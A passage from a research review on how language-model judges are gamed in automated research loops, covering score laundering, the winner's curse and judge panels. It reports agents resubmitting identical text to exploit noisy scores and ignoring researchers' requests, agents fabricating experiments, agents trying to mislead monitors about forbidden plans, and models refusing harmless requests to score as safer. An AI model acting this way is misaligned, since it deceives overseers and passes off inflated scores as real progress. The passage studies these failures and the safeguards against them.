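|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 27% | 45% | 28% | −1 |
| Default | 31% | 44% | 25% | +5 |
| Fabrication allowed | 36% | 36% | 28% | +7 |
| Cosmetic edits only | 36% | 42% | 22% | +14 |

More than a third of the papers scored higher after cosmetic edits, but 27% scored higher with no edits (first row). Compared with that control, about 9 more scores per 100 papers rose after cosmetic editing, and about 6 fewer fell. The effect is statistically significant but small, at a fifth of a standard deviation. It was larger for papers that the conference had rejected, where 42% of scores rose and 19% fell.

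The control moved so much because this judge is inconsistent. When it read each paper three times, at least one score differed for 52% to 85% of papers, depending on the prompt. It was the least consistent of the four open models that Hatzel and colleagues ran repeatedly. They chose it because its agreement with human reviewers depended less on the prompt and because they could afford to run it themselves.

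Any claim about the share of papers that improved needs an unedited control. An average needs one less, because chance rises and falls should roughly cancel across a random sample, as they did here. Baumann and colleagues don't describe rescoring unedited papers, but noise is a poor explanation for their 0.45, which is an average over a random sample. A control would still have shown how many individual rises were due to chance, and it could have revealed effects of the process itself, such as differences between the original PDF and one rebuilt from the source text.

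The weak result for fabrication surprised Hatzel and colleagues, who had expected invented results to raise scores substantially. The editing model almost always chose to add descriptions of new experiments, comparisons or ablations. They suggest that these additions may have contradicted the rest of the paper, leading the judge to mark it down. They also suggest that the model's safety training kept it from faking more evidence. This second explanation is less convincing, because the type of edit the model chose explicitly includes experiments that nobody ran.

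The results for fabrication and cosmetic edits may also not be directly comparable, because the percentages published for the fabrication setting are consistent with a set of 660 papers, not 984. Among the rejected papers in that setting, 40% of scores rose and 23% fell, close to the result for cosmetic edits. Among the accepted papers, rises and falls were nearly equal.

### Why the two studies differ

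Hatzel and colleagues say they based their default instructions on those of Baumann and colleagues but removed the parts that could lead to changes of substance. They report no significant effect for this setting. The p-value was 0.012, above both their threshold of 0.001 and the threshold of about 0.004 that a standard correction for their twelve tests would have given. The result is still compatible with a small real effect, so it is not clearly a failure to reproduce the earlier result.

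There is also some doubt about which instructions they used. Their appendix labels the wording closest to Baumann and colleagues' as "constrained", not "default". If the appendix is right, the instructions most like the originals are the ones that worked, and the studies agree on the direction of the effect, but if the main text is right, the studies disagree.

The designs differ in several other ways:

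| | Baumann and colleagues | Hatzel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 60 from ICLR | 984 from ACL Rolling Review |
| Editing | One rewrite of the whole paper, addressing every criticism | Ten rounds, each addressing one criticism |
| New content | Encouraged where the reviewer found something missing | Encouraged only in the adversarial setting |
| Judges | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3.6-35B |
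| What the judge read | The PDF | Extracted text, with tables and captions but no figures |
| Scale | 1 to 10, with decimals | 1 to 5, in half or whole points |
| Unedited papers rescored | Not described | Yes |

The freedom to add content is an obvious possible cause, but fabrication did little to raise the papers' scores in the second study. The launderer's method may explain this. A model that rewrites a whole paper at once can mention an invented experiment consistently in the abstract, results and conclusion, while one that makes ten separate edits is more likely to leave contradictions for the judge to find.

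The scale probably matters too. A gain of 0.45 on a scale from 1 to 10 corresponds to 0.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is less than half of the smallest step the judge in the second study could use. Many papers could therefore improve slightly in the judge's view and still get the same score.

The scale doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. Hatzel and colleagues don't report the average change in points, but we can estimate it roughly from the table. If every change after cosmetic editing was half a point, the average rose by about 0.07 points, equivalent to 0.15 on the ten-point scale. If every change was a whole point, the equivalent is about 0.3, still below 0.45. Neither study varied the features in the table one at a time, so we can't tell which of them caused the difference.

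### Rejected papers that try again

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated what happens when authors use a judge's review to revise a rejected paper and resubmit it. The study used 100 human-written ICLR submissions and 100 papers that a research agent wrote on the same topics. The agent predicted the results of its experiments instead of running them. One model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the panel's reviews of every paper, the authors' rebuttals and a senior reviewer's summaries. Papers with an average score of at least 6 were accepted. A model revised the others according to their reviews and resubmitted them, for up to six rounds in total.

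The panel accepted 78% of the agent's papers in the first round and 49% of the human ones, although the agent's results were all made up. People then compared the 15 same-topic pairs in which the panel had favoured the agent's paper by the widest margins. They preferred the human paper in 57% of their judgements and the agent's in 33%.

After one revision, the average score of the agent's rejected papers rose from 5.79 to 6.09, and that of the rejected human papers from 5.66 to 6.02. Both averages moved from below the acceptance mark to above it. But unlike the random sample of Baumann and colleagues, these papers were in the test because they had scored badly. Some had merely been unlucky, and their scores would tend to rise on a second reading even with no edits. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and a simple formula gives its expected size:

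expected rise = (1 − r) × (average of all papers − average of the selected papers)

Here r is the correlation between two scores for the same unedited paper. The gap in brackets is 0.27 for the human papers, whose overall average was 5.94, and 0.42 for the agent's papers, whose overall average was 6.21. If r were 0.5, chance would account for about 0.14 of the 0.36-point rise for human papers and 0.21 of the 0.30-point rise for the agent's.

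Li and colleagues don't describe an unedited control, so the true value of r is unknown. Even at r = 0, the formula gives only 0.27 for the human papers, which suggests that revision had some effect on them. For the agent's papers, chance could account for the whole rise. These estimates come from small groups of 35 human papers and 22 agent papers.

The panel had accepted all of the agent's papers by the third round, while 5% of the human papers were still unaccepted after the sixth. Only rejected papers were judged again, so some may have passed because they had several chances with a noisy judge. The human papers that were repeatedly rejected often dealt with bias, risk or the limitations of models. Real ICLR reviewers had given them middling scores, and one had been accepted at ICLR 2024.

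Another test comes closer to changing only the presentation. A model rephrased human-written papers one paragraph at a time without changing their content. With 40% of the text rephrased, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. These papers started below the average for all human-written papers, so regression to the mean may have contributed. But scores rose further as the model rephrased more of the text, which chance would not explain.

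There is also some evidence that revision can improve a paper for human readers. Li and colleagues had people check whether the agent's 22 revised papers had dealt with the judge's criticisms. After setting aside 56 criticisms that rewording could not resolve, they found that the revisions had improved the relevant passage for 81 of the other 174 (47%). Such improvements may justify part of a higher score. However, the check covered only passages linked to a criticism, so it could miss damage elsewhere, and it did not test whether people would score the whole paper higher.

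### How large is a gain of 0.45?

The average gain from laundering is about twice EvoSci's 0.22-point lead over The AI Scientist. The two figures come from different judges, and EvoSci's judges graded research proposals while the laundering experiment used finished papers. So we can't conclude that better writing produced EvoSci's lead. But rewriting alone can sometimes move a score on a similar scale by at least 0.22 points, as the polishing test also suggests.

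### Blind human review of both versions

Neither Baumann and colleagues nor Hatzel and colleagues had people review both the original and the rewritten papers. Hatzel and colleagues call for such a study, because a judge's higher score alone can't show whether a paper has improved.

Each reviewer would read one version, chosen at random, without knowing whether anyone had edited it. Nobody could review both versions blind, because they would recognise the paper. Reviewers would score soundness and clarity separately, and somebody would check every new claim and result in the rewrite against the original work. The language-model judge would also score both versions, then score the original again as a control.

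Sixty papers would probably be too few. Suppose that human scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and that two reviewers of the same paper have a correlation of 0.14. The difference between one reviewer's score for the original and another's for the rewrite then has a standard deviation of

1.5 × √(2 × (1 − 0.14)) = 1.97

A study would need about (2.8 × 1.97 / 0.45)² = 150 papers, or 300 human reviews, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.45 points at the usual 5% significance level.

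If the judge's scores rose and the humans' didn't, the rise would probably be score inflation. If both rose, higher marks for clarity but not for soundness would suggest that the writing had improved. Higher soundness marks would be harder to interpret, because people can also believe an invented ablation study, and only checking against the original work would reveal the invention.

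## What happens when a loop keeps selecting on a judge's score?

In the laundering study, a single rewrite raised a paper's score by about half a point. An automated research loop raises scores further because it keeps the highest-scoring of many candidates and often starts the next batch from it. The more the candidates differ in substance, relative to everything else that affects the score, the more of the rise reflects better work.

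### Picking the best of 100

In the sum from the first section, a score is substance plus weighted presentation plus noise. Suppose these three terms are independent of each other and each follows a bell-shaped (normal) distribution with an average of zero. Their variances then add up:

variance of score = variance of substance + variance of presentation + variance of noise

(The variance of presentation here already includes the judge's weight.) The highest of n draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, κ standard deviations above the mean, where κ depends only on n. It is 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. The winner's score is therefore above average by

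rise in score = κ × √(variance of score)

To find how much of this is substance, we need to know what a high score implies about substance. With normal distributions, the expected substance rises in a straight line with the score, and the slope is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the score. Since substance is independent of the other two terms, its covariance with the score is simply its own variance. So

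rise in substance = rise in score × (variance of substance / variance of score)

The same holds for presentation and noise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives this rule for a score equal to true quality plus noise.

If all three terms have a standard deviation of 1, the variance of the score is 3 and the best of 100 scores is about 2.51 × √3 = 4.3 above average. Substance accounts for a third of that, about 1.4. If the candidates are more alike in substance, with a standard deviation of 0.3, substance contributes just 0.09 of the total variance of 2.09, or 4%. The best score is still about 3.6 above average, but that candidate's substance is only about 0.16 above average.

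| Candidates | Score, substance spread 1 | Substance | Score, substance spread 0.3 | Substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1.8 | +0.6 | +1.5 | +0.06 |
| 16 | +3.1 | +1.0 | +2.6 | +0.11 |
| 100 | +4.3 | +1.4 | +3.6 | +0.16 |

The real judge achieves 58% of the possible gain in substance in the first loop and 21% in the second, although the two loops look almost equally successful from the scores alone. A judge that measured substance perfectly would have selected a candidate 2.5 above average in the first loop and 0.75 above average in the second.

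The gap between the winner's score and its actual quality is an example of the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. The gap appears even if the judge's scores for each candidate are right on average.

Grading the winner again would reveal how much luck raised its first score. In the equal-spread case, the score would fall from 4.3 to about 2.9, which would still include the 1.4 points from presentation. Grading every candidate four times and averaging would raise the gain in substance from 1.4 to 1.7, but further repeats could not raise it above 1.8. When substance varies by only 0.3, four gradings raise the gain from 0.16 to just 0.19.

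The assumption of independence may be wrong in either direction. If better ideas tend to come with clearer write-ups, selecting for presentation also selects for some substance. If a generator polishes its weak results more than its strong ones, substance accounts for even less of the score gain than the formula suggests.

### From one generation to the next

Rewording a proposal takes much less work than trying a different method, so if a loop is set up to produce variety with little work, its proposals will differ mostly in wording. The right-hand columns of the table show this case.

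The effect builds up when each winner becomes the parent of the next batch. Suppose 100 new versions inherit the parent's substance and presentation and vary around them by the same amounts as before. The judge's noise is new each time, so it doesn't accumulate. After five generations:

| | Substance spread 1 | Substance spread 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | +7.2 | +0.8 |
| Presentation | +7.2 | +8.7 |
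| Luck in the last grade | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| Score | +15.9 | +11.2 |

No real judge has a scale this long, and writing can only improve so much. But the second loop would record steady progress as long as its judge kept rewarding better prose.

This example also assumes that changes are neutral on average, but most changes to good work make it worse. If each new version starts out 0.2 lower in substance than its parent, selection recovers only 0.16 of that in the second loop. The work then gets slightly worse every generation, while its score, apart from noise, still rises by about 1.7.

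Selection also gets harder as the candidates become more alike. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) describes a loop that turns pictures of tables into web-page code. The judges did well in evaluation-style tests, but their scores did not guide the loop usefully. They gave tied scores to between 37.5% and 49.1% of pairs of different outputs, and ties were common even when a standard accuracy measure showed a real difference. A loop that compares 100 versions of one research proposal faces the same difficulty, although table recognition is a very different task from research.

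A rising score is poor evidence of progress when the judge's scores also guide the search. *Evolving and Executing Research Plans via Double-Loop Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) reports that the average score of a system's research plans rose with each generation until the fourth, then levelled off. The paper concludes that the system found better solutions, and notes that scores rose on two different review forms. The second form is a weak check because a language model filled it in too and could reward the same features of the writing. Ding and colleagues warn that an agent that keeps revising a paper for a judge from its own model family can improve what the judge sees without improving the result.

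### The winner's curse without a judge

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), Hu and Tang measured the effect of noise separately. They had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by topic or solving school mathematics problems. In each generation the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test items. Fixed rules marked the answers, so persuasive writing could not raise the score. Hu and Tang measured true accuracy on a further 600 items that the loop never used for selection.

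When the loop selected on 16 items, its final score was 13 to 20 percentage points above the true accuracy, depending on the task and model. With 256 items the gap was 1 to 5 points. Hu and Tang had fixed the design and hypotheses before these runs began.

Part of the exaggeration comes from keeping only changes that appear to be improvements. If a change lowers accuracy by 5 points and the test has a standard error of 5 points, the change has a 16% chance of looking like an improvement. When it does, it appears to raise accuracy by about 2.6 points on average. Harmful changes were common. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4% to 39% of new versions in the exploratory runs were better than the version they would have replaced.

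GEPA, an existing tool for improving prompts, also produced inflated validation scores. With 16 items, the scores showed a gain of 18.8 points in classifying bank customers' questions, when the true gain was 1.2. On mathematics problems, they showed a gain of 6.2 points for a program that was 0.9 points worse.

More test items made the loops' reports more accurate but didn't always lead to better instructions. For the smaller Qwen model, the true gain on sorting questions grew from 13.7 to 24.2 points, while mathematics showed no clear improvement. Stricter rules for accepting a change did not help over whole runs. This may be because a version with a lucky score is hard to beat on the same items, so even a simple loop accepts fewer changes after a while.

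Hu and Tang also scored the first and latest versions on 64 items not used in selection. This removed the average bias from the reported gain, although individual estimates were still typically off by about 6 points. A research loop could do the same with a fresh set of experiments. New gradings by the same judge would remove only the inflation that comes from lucky scores.

### When more selection makes the result worse

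If the three terms were independent and normal, and changes were neutral on average, more selection would waste effort but never reduce substance. Over-optimisation is more serious. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the point where a higher score on the stand-in measure goes with lower true quality.

Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements of this in 2022. They studied reward models, which are trained on human preferences and are a forerunner of today's judges. Human labels were too expensive for the experiment, so they treated a large reward model's scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the large model's preferences. They then either selected the answers that a small model scored highest or trained a language model to write answers that it scored highly, and they scored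 those answers with the large model.

The true score first rose and then fell. For picking the best of n answers, it followed the curve

true score = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the generator would normally write. It is the square root of log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.9 for the best of 100 and 3.2 for the best of 60,000. The constants α and β depend on the small model. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and twice as far out the selected answers are no better than unselected ones. Training the generator on the scores gave a similar rise and fall, with log d in place of the last d.

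The decline was less severe with reward models that were larger or trained on more data. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike those in the small model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the model would keep rewarding length even when the extra text was no longer useful.

The experiment used models from the GPT-3 generation, and the "true" scores also came from a model, so the exact curves can't be applied to a modern judge of research. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that train a generator directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse, which suggests that blocking one known shortcut may not be enough.

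Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, provide newer evidence from a setting much closer to research, because the data determine whether a hypothesis is true. They used two public tables that record how well thousands of machine-learning set-ups perform. A generator proposed hypotheses of the form "this change helps more when that other setting is in place", and a program checked each one against the tables. Claude Opus then improved the generator's harness (the instructions and workflow around the model) over three rounds. In one version of the experiment, the fitness function was a judge's rating of the hypotheses for novelty and quality.

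The judge's ratings rose on both tables and for all three generators, but the share of true hypotheses fell by between 46% and 68%. Initially, about 79% of Claude Sonnet's hypotheses about the first table were true, so a fall of that size would leave roughly three or four in ten true.

We should expect a search for novelty to lower the share of true claims somewhat, since surprising claims are less often true. On one of the two tables, however, the share also fell among claims of the same type, so a shift towards riskier types can't fully explain the decline there. On the other table, Yang and Shi could not separate the two causes. They had predicted the result in advance, but it comes from a single run of the optimiser and the one harness it produced.

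The same study shows that selection can help when the score depends on facts. Another run of the optimiser rewarded hypotheses that were true and that other models had considered unlikely. It produced a harness in which the generator drafts 30 hypotheses and keeps 10. With Sonnet on the first table, the share of true hypotheses rose from 79% to 83%. The number of true hypotheses per set of ten, minus the number a panel of models expected, rose by 1.8. Yang and Shi picked this harness out of 19 evaluations and then confirmed it in new runs. The size of the gain is uncertain because the same few hypotheses kept recurring.

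### Submitting the same text again

If a leaderboard keeps the highest score a text has ever received, a generator can raise its score from a noisy judge by submitting the same text repeatedly. With a noise spread of 1, the best of 100 gradings of a single text would be 2.5 points above its average. In the earlier example where substance varied by 0.3, grading 100 different candidates raised the score by 3.6, so resubmission gets about 70% of that rise without any new writing.

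In 2026, the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, saw agents discover this for themselves. In each experiment, four to six Claude agents worked on a task, typically for 16 hours. They submitted findings, received scores, and could see one another's work and a shared leaderboard.

The most open-ended task was to gather evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude had "parasitised" the AI safety community, meaning that researchers pick up the model's opinions by talking to it. Language-model judges scored the post. The team hoped the agents would add evidence and improve the argument, but the agents soon worked out how the judges operated and noticed that the scores were noisy. One agent reported that the same content had scored 5.75 once and 3.0 another time. All the agents ended up submitting identical text in the hope of a higher score. After about 150 submissions,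 the post had hardly changed apart from some wording and the order of its sentences.

The team tried to stop this in three ways:

- It asked the agents, in comments on their submissions, to try something new. They made slightly larger changes to the wording, saw no improvement and went back to resubmitting.
- It changed how the score weighted the different judges. The agents worked out that half the score now came from a debate about the post, ran practice debates on their own models, and concluded that this score was noisy as well.
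- It gave them a draft that a human researcher had been writing separately. They submitted it, saw that it scored poorly and dropped it.

These requests conflicted with the original instruction to maximise the score, which the agents kept following. A second run used an older model (Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5), lasted 16 hours instead of 6 and had no interventions, but it went much the same way. One agent in that run restarted with no memory of the contest and began collecting data from a research forum, but it went back to trying to maximise its score once it lost first place.

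The task may have encouraged this behaviour, because its conclusion was fixed in advance and it called for arguments on only one side. The team acknowledges that the agents may have inferred that misrepresenting results was acceptable. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often agents would do the same on an ordinary research question.

The behaviour also occurs when the score doesn't come from a language-model judge. In another Arcadia run, the agents had to teach a model sets of made-up concepts, and the score was accuracy on hidden test data. One agent decided that the differences between its best versions were mostly noise and made more than ten nearly identical submissions. When the team asked about its goals, it said that the final ranking would use its highest score, and that without the competition it would have stopped much earlier. An agent's account of its own motives is weak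 evidence, but the submissions fit this explanation. The researcher in charge had thought the run went well.

In Arcadia's most successful run, the agents had to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular input, that would survive further training. Their first methods already got full marks, so the score was useless for selecting better ones. The agents designed harder tests, used them to improve their methods, and found a way to make the backdoor last. A repeat run went in the same direction. The team thinks the agents could pursue the purpose of the task because they couldn't raise the score any further. That is plausible, but the task also differed from the blog post task because an agent can test whether a backdoor survives training and has no comparable test for whether an essay is good.

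### Scoring the trained model instead of the write-up

In August 2026, Anthropic published a larger study in which the write-up had no direct effect on the main score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each method trained a model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program then tested that model on three to five benchmarks. On some benchmarks, a language model grades the trained model's answers, but it never receives the agent's description of its method.

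Before any training, an agent still had to write up its method in a short paper that covered the motivation, earlier work, training objective and data, but no results. The system locked the text so the agent couldn't adjust its explanation to fit the outcome. One monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions. Another compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if the two differed in any important way or if the paper left out a detail needed to repeat the work.

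The agents proposed 1,601 methods. A monitor that read the full records flagged 39 of them (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had run the same method again hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent copied the format of a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some methods fell into more than one group. Only one flagged method, a lucky repeat of one that already worked well, reached the top three for its problem. The true number could be higher because the monitor was also a language model and could have missed some attempts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports cheating elsewhere that no judge of writing could prevent, such as agents reading stored answer keys.

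Honest selection also exaggerates the results. Chen and colleagues say that the best method's score on each problem is too high because it was the highest of about 150. If all 150 methods were equally good, the top score would be too high by about 2.6 times the typical measurement error. The gains were not just luck, however, since the top-ranked method for each of the ten problems beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw.

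Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered for generalisation. When one team of agents tried to make a model resist malicious instructions, with a single benchmark as the score, its best method closed 71% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. On two related held-out benchmarks, it closed −12% and 2% of the gap. So a loop can over-optimise a score even when no judge is rating prose.

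Chen and colleagues also checked whether methods higher on the leaderboard did better in a test that did not count towards the ranking. In this test, one language model holds a difficult conversation with the trained model, and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Malicious instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
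| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Lowest tenth | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. Moving from there to the top raised the benchmark score but barely changed behaviour in the conversations. We would expect this if the methods near the top differed mainly in luck and in how well they suited the benchmarks. But with only four methods for each of two problems, behaviour could also have kept improving too slowly to detect.

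In two further runs, twelve agents spent a week selecting directly on a judge's ratings of such conversations, covering a new list of ten safety problems at once. In the run with a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring version got 48 points, while the best version that passed the team's checks got 22. The highest-scoring version was safer on most counts partly because it also refused harmless requests. The team had expected this and had set a limit on refusals in advance, which 69 of the 73 rejected versions broke. Without that limit, the loop would have selected a less helpful model and recorded it as the week's best result.

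In another experiment, on two of the problems, agents could train a method only if a judge with web search rated how surprising it was above 60 on a scale from 1 to 100. The winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. Ideas from human researchers were rated 36 and 41, respectively.

On the benchmarks, the more novel methods did better than the original ones for sycophancy and about equally well for power seeking. In the conversation test, the novel method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy, where it hardly improved on the untrained model. There was only one such run for each problem, so the difference between the two problems could be chance. The agents could resubmit a rejected proposal as often as they liked, so some methods may have passed because of a new description or a lucky rating. The higher novelty scores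 therefore don't show how much more original the methods were.

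## Which safeguards make a judge harder to game?

An undeserved high score can come from any of the three terms in a judge's score: false content that the judge counts as substance, presentation that raises the score, or luck. Restricting what the judge reads, for example by locking the write-up before any results exist, mainly reduces the weight on presentation. Judges often still have to read ordinary prose, in which case a research group can add more judges, ask them narrower questions, limit how candidates earn their scores, and have people check the results.

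### How many judges is a panel worth?

A panel averages the scores of several judges or takes a majority vote. Averaging reduces noise and dilutes a preference that only one judge has. If one judge in five favours confident prose, the average gives confidence a fifth of the weight that this judge does. Averaging doesn't remove a preference that all the judges share, as with EvoSci's merged reviews.

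To see how much a panel helps, suppose that each of n judges makes errors with variance σ², and that the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The error of their average score then has a variance of

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If the judges' errors were independent, the variance would be σ² divided by the number of judges. The panel is therefore worth this many independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

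| Judges on the panel | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.39 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 32 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| No limit | 5.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, five judges count as 1.7, and no number of judges can count as more than 2.

Early results for panels were encouraging. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed a "panel of LLM evaluators" and tested one of three small models from different companies. On three sets of factual questions, the panel agreed with human graders better than GPT-4 did, at about a seventh of the cost. On one set, its kappa was 0.76, against 0.63 for GPT-4. But GPT-4 reached 0.73 when prompted not to overthink, and on another set one of the small models narrowly beat the panel. The judges only had to decide whether an answer matched a reference answer,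 so the results are weak evidence of how well panels would grade research.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how independent the judges on a panel of language models are. Nine models from seven companies answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each question, the majority answer from 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions; if their errors were independent, fewer than one such question would be expected. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

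Some of these errors came from ambiguous questions on which people also disagreed. But the panel was worth only 2.7 judges even on questions where at least 80% of the people gave the same answer. Choosing models from different companies also helped very little. The average correlation was 0.39 between models from different companies and about 0.44 between models from the same company. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60.

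The panel was right on 72.0% of the questions, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 67.5% for the average member. On two similar sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Without trusted labels, though, a group can't know which judge is best, so a panel is still useful as protection against picking a poor one. A panel did better in *SynthAVE* (2026), where it beat each of its 21 judge set-ups at labelling online shopping products, even though the set-ups were together worth about 2.6 independent judges.

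### Why different models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Replacing the weaker models in a panel of judges with stronger ones may therefore make the panel less diverse.

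Majority votes are less accurate when many models make the same mistake. For 98.4% of the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models gave the right answer. But a majority vote was right on only 84.3% of them, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

A group can look for judges that make different errors instead of adding more judges. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were worth only about two independent votes on tasks like Kohli's. They then built panels of five or seven from the most accurate judges and replaced at most two members of each. The replacements were individually less accurate, but their errors overlapped less with those of the other members. With panel size unchanged, a measure of diversity rose by 25–56%, and accuracy rose slightly, by 0.1–1.1 percentage points.

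A single judge that fails completely can also distort an average. If three judges give a proposal 7, 7 and 0, the average is 4.7 but the median is 7. In *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) recorded a zero whenever a judge's answer was too badly formatted for their program to read, which happened to the smallest judge on 33% of one set of prompts. They recommend the geometric median, which extends the ordinary median to judges that score several criteria at once. It did better than averaging when they deliberately corrupted some judges' scores, but worse when the errors were ordinary random ones. No kind of median helps when most of the judges share a fault.

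All these studies used questions with known answers or ratings of chatbot replies. Judges of research could share more or fewer of their errors than the judges in these studies did, and a group can only find out by comparing its own judges with trusted labels. In the laundering study, the GPT judge and Claude agreed much better than human reviewers did, which is some reason to expect shared preferences.

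### Combining many measures of success

A loop can also combine several definitions of success, so that a flaw in one has less effect. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, tested this on programs for a classic computer science problem in which many true-or-false variables must be set so that a long list of conditions all hold. Language-model agents wrote 414 solvers and 42 scoring functions, which were programs that ranked the solvers by their experimental results, such as how quickly solving time grew with problem size.

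The system weighted each function by how well its ranking agreed with the others, measured by the median Kendall's tau, and gave less weight to older functions. A function whose ranking mostly disagreed with the rest got no weight. The weighted average of the rankings then guided the search.

Combining scoring functions corrected at least one serious misjudgement. A scoring function supplied at the start ranked one solver second out of 414 because its results on small puzzles followed a neat curve, although nobody had tried it on large ones. The combined ranking put it 172nd. But combining functions did not always lead to better solvers. In one run, the original function alone produced a solver that could handle puzzles with 2,560 variables, though a repeat run with the same settings reached only 640. A comparable run with the combined ranking reached 1,280.

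Zhang and colleagues also identify an "echo chamber" problem. A group of 23 similar functions held 74% of the weight, and the method can't distinguish a majority that is right from one that shares a fault. All the functions came from agents running on the same model, which makes shared faults more likely. The functions scored measurements, not prose, so the study doesn't show that combining several judges' criteria would protect a research loop from persuasive writing.

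### Turning a vague goal into a checklist

Checklists of specific questions should reduce both the noise in a judge's scores and the weight it gives to presentation. A judge asked "Is this a good paper?" can reward almost anything, including style, but it has much less room to do so when asked "Does the paper compare its method with the strongest earlier one?"

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution without an Oracle*, built a whole evolutionary loop on this principle. An "oracle" here is a program that can calculate how good a solution is, like the evaluators in AlphaEvolve. Their system, called MADE, needs no oracle and works in these steps:

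1. One agent splits the user's request into separate requirements. For a chart, these might include "Is it a scatter plot?" and "Does it have a title?"
2. A second agent produces four candidate solutions.
3. The system runs any code, so that the judge sees the finished chart or program.
4. The judge marks each requirement as met or not met and explains what is wrong. A candidate's fitness is the share of requirements it meets.
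5. The best candidates survive, and the second agent uses the judge's comments to write improved versions. The loop repeats this for up to three rounds.

The generator was GPT-4.1 nano, and the judge was the stronger GPT-4o. On DevAI, a set of software projects with detailed requirements, the first round met 48.5% of the requirements and the final round met 61.9%, compared with 39.9% for the best competing system. On a hard set of writing tasks with many constraints, the share of answers that satisfied every constraint rose from 72% for the generator alone to 95% with the loop. A judge's average score for charts rose from 46 to 60 out of 100. It rose only to 54 when the loop passed on the judge's marks without its comments, so the comments themselves seem to have helped.

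These results are good evidence that a loop can use a judge's feedback to meet more of a list of stated requirements. But the system did not complete more whole projects, which requires meeting every requirement. Over the three rounds, its completions fell from two of the 55 DevAI projects (3.64%) to one (1.82%), though this may be chance. The best competitor completed three (5.45%). Still, a fitness function that counts requirements gives the same credit for a minor requirement as for the one that makes the program work.

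The judge agent itself measured the gains on the charts and on a set of reasoning tasks, where the average score rose from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5. As in other loops that select on a judge's scores, these gains are weak evidence of better work. Zhao and colleagues report no human ratings on any of their four benchmarks. They also didn't run the same loop with a single overall score in place of the checklist, so we can't tell how much the checklist contributed.

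The judge was consistent. When it scored charts repeatedly with extra randomness, the intraclass correlation was 0.895 for a single score and 0.988 for the average of ten. These values depend on how much the charts differed in quality, and they would be lower for a set of nearly identical candidates. They measure reliability, so they don't show that the scores were valid.

A generator can also game a checklist by writing whatever gets the items ticked. If the checklist requires an ablation study, for example, a judge that reads the paper but not the run logs may accept an invented one. A checklist also can't cover a quality that nobody thought to list.

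### Rules for scoring and resubmission

Some safeguards change how the loop uses a score and leave the judge as it is.

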